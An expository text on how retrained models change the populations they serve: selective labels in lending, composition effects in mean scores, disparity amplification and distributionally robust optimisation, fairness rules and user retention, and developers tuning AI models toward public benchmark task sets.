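A bank learns whether applicants will repay only by lending to them. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on accepted applicants alone can fail completely, even if the population doesn't respond to the policy.

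In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest, and the bank's model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can't be negative. If the bank had data on everyone, its best choice would be θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance. But if θ starts above zero and the bank accepts only applicants with a predicted chance of at least 50%, it lends only to those with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, and the bank never learns that they would repay because it never lends to them.

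Valdrighi and colleagues propose to train on the worst plausible case for rejected applicants. The bank assumes a limit on how fast the chance of repaying can change as the feature changes, so similar applicants have similar chances. The records of accepted applicants then give a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. In a lending simulation, the average width of these ranges fell to about 0.08, and retraining with this method stayed closer to the true stable policy than retraining with any other method that lacked the rejected applicants' outcomes.

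This depends on choosing the right limit. The bank can't work that out from accepted applicants alone, because the people it rejects may differ in ways its records don't show. In one version of the simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the limit by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A real bank that did this would lend to some people it expected to default, and those who did default would bear part of the cost.

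## Averages over a population that the policy selects

A service loses data on users who give up and leave, just as a bank does on applicants it rejects. Those users also drop out of the service's average score, so the score can rise because the service failed them.

Suppose a speech recogniser has 1,000 users, and each user's score is the share of requests it gets right. The 900 native speakers score 0.9 and the 100 non-native speakers score 0.3, for a mean of 0.84. The non-native speakers then quit, and the native speakers' score slips to 0.89. The mean rises to 0.89, although nobody is better off and the total score falls from 840 to 801.

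Part of a change in a mean comes from changes in people's scores. The rest is a composition effect, which comes from a change in who is in the average. To separate the two, let w be a group's share of the users and s its mean score before the change, and let w′ and s′ be the same quantities afterwards. Then

change in the mean = Σ w′(s′ − s) + Σ (w′ − w)s,

where the sums run over the groups. The within-group part, Σ w′(s′ − s), is −0.01, because the native speakers are now the only users and their score fell by 0.01. The composition effect is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, and together they give the rise of 0.05. The non-native speakers' later score, which nobody could measure, has no influence on the result because their later share is zero.

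If a group with share w of the population and mean score s leaves, and nobody else's score changes, the overall mean m rises by w(m − s)/(1 − w). A service can therefore raise its mean score by losing any group whose mean is below m.

### Why training on the average can drive a group out

This can happen without anyone wanting users to leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on its current users. The number of users in each group changes as follows:

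users next round = users now × ν(R) + b.

Here R is the group's expected loss, ν(R) is the share of its users who stay each round, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new users per round. If the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, a group with 1,000 new users a round settles at 10,000 users when the error rate is 10% and at 2,000 when it is 50%.

Training on the average gives each group a weight equal to its share. A group that shrinks has less influence on the next model, which then serves it worse, so more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

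It can begin from perfect equality. In one of their examples, the model estimates a single number, half the users have the value 1 and half have −1, and the loss is the squared error. An estimate of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. Suppose a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round, and chance gives the group at 1 a few extra users. About 1/e of this surplus would stay even if the estimate remained at 0. The surplus also pulls the estimate towards 1, which retains additional users equal to about 2/e of the surplus. So the imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, until the estimate reaches one group's value.

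The researchers also simulated a classifier for two groups that each gained 1,000 users a round. One rule was accurate for both groups, but the best rule for either group alone got only half of the other group's cases right. The classifier worked well for both groups at first. One group then became slightly smaller by chance, and retraining began to favour the other. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group dropped sharply after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from that group.

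Later work connected this process to performative stability. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), group A makes up 70% of users and has the value 1, while group B has the value 0. The model again predicts a single number and is scored by squared error, so retraining sets the prediction to A's share of users. Each round, A's share rises by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. It goes from 0.70 to 0.74, then to 0.79, and by the sixth round no group B users remain. The average loss has fallen from 0.21 to zero, and the final policy is performatively stable.

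An agent that anticipated the departures would cause them sooner. If it predicted 1 from the start, B would be gone in three rounds, and the average losses over the whole process would total 0.60 instead of 0.78. When the score is a mean over current users, an agent that takes the population as given doesn't protect the minority, and one that optimises with its effect on the population in mind can be worse for them.

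Recent data from a commercial music platform are consistent with this pattern. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions and counted users as having left if they went 30 days without any activity. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. This doesn't prove that poor recommendations drove the niche users away, because people with unusual tastes may differ in other ways.

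In Shashidhar and colleagues' mathematical model, niche users eventually leave altogether if the majority's share is above a threshold, but the threshold changes as users join and leave. In one simulation with groups of equal size, both groups became more active at first, then one left. Early growth in every group's activity is therefore weak evidence that all the groups will stay.

Who joins a platform can also depend on who already uses it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform where a new user is more likely to come from the larger group. One group ended up with 8.9% of the users, although it was not under-represented at the start. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of drift from a balanced population.

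### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, which trains for the worst case over a range of possible populations. It suits services that don't know which groups their users belong to. If P is the distribution of current cases, the agent minimises

max E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q,

where the maximum is over every distribution Q within a distance r of P. The distance is the mean over P of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is how many times as likely a case is under Q as under P. Setting r = (1/α − 1)² makes the range wide enough to include any minority with a share of at least α. For the non-native speakers, with a share of 10%, r would be 81.

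No such group's loss can then exceed the worst-case loss. In practice, the agent picks a cutoff η, ignores cases with losses below it and minimises the average of (ℓ − η)² over the rest. The non-native speakers have a loss of 0.7 and the native speakers 0.1, so a cutoff between these values would concentrate training on the non-native speakers.

This guarantee can last for many rounds. If the ceiling is low enough and each group makes up a sufficient share of the new users, each group keeps enough users to stay above the minimum share, so the same ceiling applies in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the ceiling is hard to check in practice. In their two-group simulation, DRO kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

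They also asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system. Each person received tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. They trained five systems on the average loss and five with DRO, varying the share of African-American English in the training data from 10% to 90%. After ten tweets, each person rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

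The researchers used these answers to simulate retention over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight drop for the majority. But the participants only reported what they would do, and the researchers assigned them a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects the cases with high losses, which may not belong to a disadvantaged group. Training can concentrate on a few very hard cases within an otherwise well-served group, or on false data from someone imitating a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans and admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

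Peet-Pare and colleagues proved in 2022 that robust retraining can settle down when people respond to it, but *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls their assumptions unrealistic. Jin and colleagues give an example in which it never settles. Two groups have values of 1 and −1, and each group grows as the estimate moves towards its value. At an estimate of 0.2, the group at −1 has the higher loss, so the agent gives it more weight and moves the estimate to −0.2. The group at 1 then has the higher loss, so the agent moves the estimate back to 0.2, and it alternates between the two forever.

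That example is weaker evidence against DRO than it looks, because the agent chooses its weights from the losses under the old model. If the agent solved the full worst-case problem, it would choose 0, where both groups have the same loss, and stay there.

Jin and colleagues instead propose adding a penalty to the average loss. The penalty is the sum over groups of share × (loss)², multiplied by a chosen strength. They prove that retraining converges if the population's sensitivity is below a threshold, which falls as the penalty gets stronger. In their simulations, the penalty reduced the gap between groups. But it weights each group by its current share, so a group that has left contributes nothing to it.

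Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, use DRO for a different problem, where the agent may have the wrong distribution map. Their agent minimises the worst performative risk over all maps close to its estimated one. If the true map is among these, the true risk is at most this worst case. In a simulation of loan applicants who respond more or less strongly than the lender assumes, this method reduced the worst-case risk when the lender's assumption could be far off. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) extends the idea to performatively stable policies and gives two retraining methods that converge to a robust stable policy.

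Xue and Sun also simulated a majority and a minority that no single linear rule could serve well. The performatively optimal policy had the lowest risk over the whole population but the widest gap between the groups. Giving more weight to high losses narrowed the gap and raised the overall risk. Training didn't require group labels, but choosing the weight required a small labelled sample.

### Fairness rules and who stays

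An organisation that does know people's groups could impose a fairness rule every time it retrains. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, found that common rules can make the imbalance worse. They used almost the same retention model and considered four rules:

- the same cutoff for both groups
- equal rates of acceptance
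- equal false positive rates, meaning that the model wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified people in each group
- equal expected losses.

Suppose people leave when the model is inaccurate for them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under each of the first three rules, a group's share keeps falling once it starts to fall. A model can satisfy the rule exactly and still have different losses on the two groups, and training on average loss favours the larger group as far as the rule allows. If both groups gain the same number of new users each round, but one keeps 95% of its users and the other keeps 80%, the first ends up four times as large.

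Equal losses prevent this, because both groups then leave at the same rate and each group's share of the population matches its share of new users. More generally, the quantity to equalise is whatever drives people away. If rejected loan applicants never return, equal acceptance rates would probably do more to retain both groups than equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues admit that organisations rarely know exactly why people leave. Equalising losses can also make the model worse for the group it serves well.

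Some fairness rules change the people in a population as well as who stays in it. Zhang and colleagues describe a lender that approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. To do this, it may lend to more people who can't repay in the group with weaker scores, and their defaults lower that group's scores further. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat such delayed effects as a case of performative prediction.

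### Choosing what to average

The speech recogniser example shows how much the choice of objective matters. In the table, people who quit count as 0 under any objective that still includes them.

| Objective | Before | After | How selection alone can raise it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over current users | 0.84 | 0.89 | Losing below-average users or attracting above-average ones | Ignores everyone who left |
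| Mean over the original 1,000 users | 0.84 | 0.801 | It can't, unless quitting has too high a value | Someone must value quitting, and newcomers don't count |
| Total over current users | 840 | 801 | Attracting anyone with a positive score | Can favour many poorly served users over fewer well-served ones |
| Worst group among current users | 0.3 | 0.89 | Losing the worst group | Can harm most users for a tiny gain elsewhere |
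| Worst of the original groups | 0.3 | 0 | It can't, unless quitting has too high a value | Both problems of a fixed population, and harm to most users |

Measuring only the worst-off group does not prevent false improvement if that group can disappear. Among current users, this measure rises from 0.3 to 0.89, a much larger false improvement than the mean shows. Even with fixed groups, the measure would improve if a policy raised the non-native speakers from 0.3 to 0.31 by lowering the native speakers from 0.9 to 0.5. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their aim to John Rawls's principle of doing as well as possible for the worst-off, and accept that it is open to the same standard criticisms, including extreme aversion to risk.

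Whether a total rewards departures depends on where its zero is set. The recogniser's total score fell from 840 to 801, but if each user's error rate is counted as a loss, its total loss also fell, from 160 to 99. An agent that minimises total loss gains from every departure, including those of well-served users. The total score has the opposite bias, since 3,000 users at 0.3 would give a total of 900, which is higher than the 840 from the original 1,000 users. A total makes most sense when a score of zero means that someone is no better off than without the service.

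The mean over a fixed population is the hardest to improve by selection, but computing it requires estimating how well off the people who quit are. If the non-native speakers find something else worth 0.3 to them, the mean over the original users is 0.831. It would rise above 0.84 only if their alternative were worth more than 0.39, in which case leaving would have made them better off. The service can't learn what the alternative is worth from its own records, so it would have to survey former users.

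When there are several providers, people may benefit from leaving one for another. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model groups that move towards providers with lower losses for them, while each provider retrains on its current users. They prove that the average loss over the whole population, counting each person at whichever provider they use, never rises. At a stable outcome, each group generally uses a single provider. A small group may do better than it would if there were only one provider, because one of several may specialise in serving it.

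A small group may remain badly served even when people can choose between providers. Suppose 45% of people have an ideal policy of 0, 45% have an ideal of 1, and 10% have an ideal of 5, and each person's loss is the squared distance between their ideal and their provider's policy. Two providers would do best at 0.5 and 5, for an average loss of 0.225. But they can also get stuck at 0 and about 1.73, with an average loss of 1.31. The small group then has a loss of about 10.7, but switching providers would increase it, and neither provider can reduce the loss of its current users by changing its policy. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, adding providers lowered the overall loss but raised it for some groups.

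### When people compete for the same places

All of these objectives assume that each person's score doesn't depend on how the policy treats others. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 50 vacancies. A job centre trains 20 people, and their chance of finding a job rises from 50% to 80%. The trainees take 16 of the jobs and leave 34 for the other 80 people, whose chance falls to 42.5%. Adding up the individual effects would wrongly predict that 56 people will find work. An experiment comparing trained and untrained people would find a gap of 37.5 percentage points, although the programme created no jobs.

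Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, study policies whose value depends on a later allocation of this kind. A ride-hailing company may offer drivers bonuses, for example, but the value of these depends on how it then matches drivers to passengers. In their framework, a policy π changes the cost cᵢ of each possible match, and its value is

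E[min Σ cᵢ(π)xᵢ],

where xᵢ is 1 if match i goes ahead and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is over all allocations that respect limits such as one passenger per driver. An average effect per driver can't replace this calculation, because the bonuses may change which matches the company makes.

Estimating this value introduces a further error. Suppose two drivers would each cost 10, but each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the policy picks the driver with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three-quarters of the time and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9 although the true cost is 10. Guo and colleagues call this optimisation bias and correct for it by perturbing the estimates. Their method suits a company that runs the allocation itself, but it is harder to apply to a labour market, where nobody assigns workers to jobs by solving a known optimisation problem.

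### Benchmarks that developers train for

A public benchmark scores AI models by their average result over a set of tasks. The set is fixed, but developers can concentrate on the tasks in it. Suppose people need 20 equally important tasks and a benchmark contains ten of them. A developer shifts its effort toward these ten, so their average score rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the average on the other ten falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The benchmark score improves, but the average over all 20 tasks falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The developer can do this without ever seeing the test questions, because it only needs to know what kinds of task the benchmark contains.

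*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. It proves that if the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed, published selection can guarantee that the developer builds the model best for society. Whatever the selection, the missing tasks could be ones that make a different model better.

Their remedy is to keep the tasks private and score the model on one chosen at random. The developer then has to prepare for everything it thinks the evaluator might ask. Developers often know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't, so a developer that overestimates the evaluator's knowledge will train for those too. The resulting model falls short of the best one by at most

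4B × TV,

where B is the largest difference that a change of model can make to a score on any task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of tasks.

A single task gives a very noisy score, but using more tasks reveals more about the test to the developer. If the evaluator reveals k tasks each round, the noise variance is roughly proportional to 1/k, and the developer has seen kt tasks after t rounds. If there are N tasks in all and the developer's initial beliefs match their real importance, the shortfall is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and eight revealed each round, this bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds.

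Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep looking for tasks they have missed, such as by following up users' reports of failures. They tested this in a simulation based on results from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulation had eight underlying skills, and the evaluator initially knew of tasks for only four. The model's shortfall kept growing without corrections, but with them it grew at first and then shrank. Faster corrections allowed the evaluator to reveal more tasks each round.

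Real evaluators may be too slow for this to work well. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. The theory depends on developers' beliefs, which nobody can measure reliably.

Changing the tasks in a benchmark also creates composition effects. If an evaluator drops the tasks that every model has solved, average scores fall even though no model has become worse. To compare old and new models fairly, the evaluator has to run both on the same tasks.
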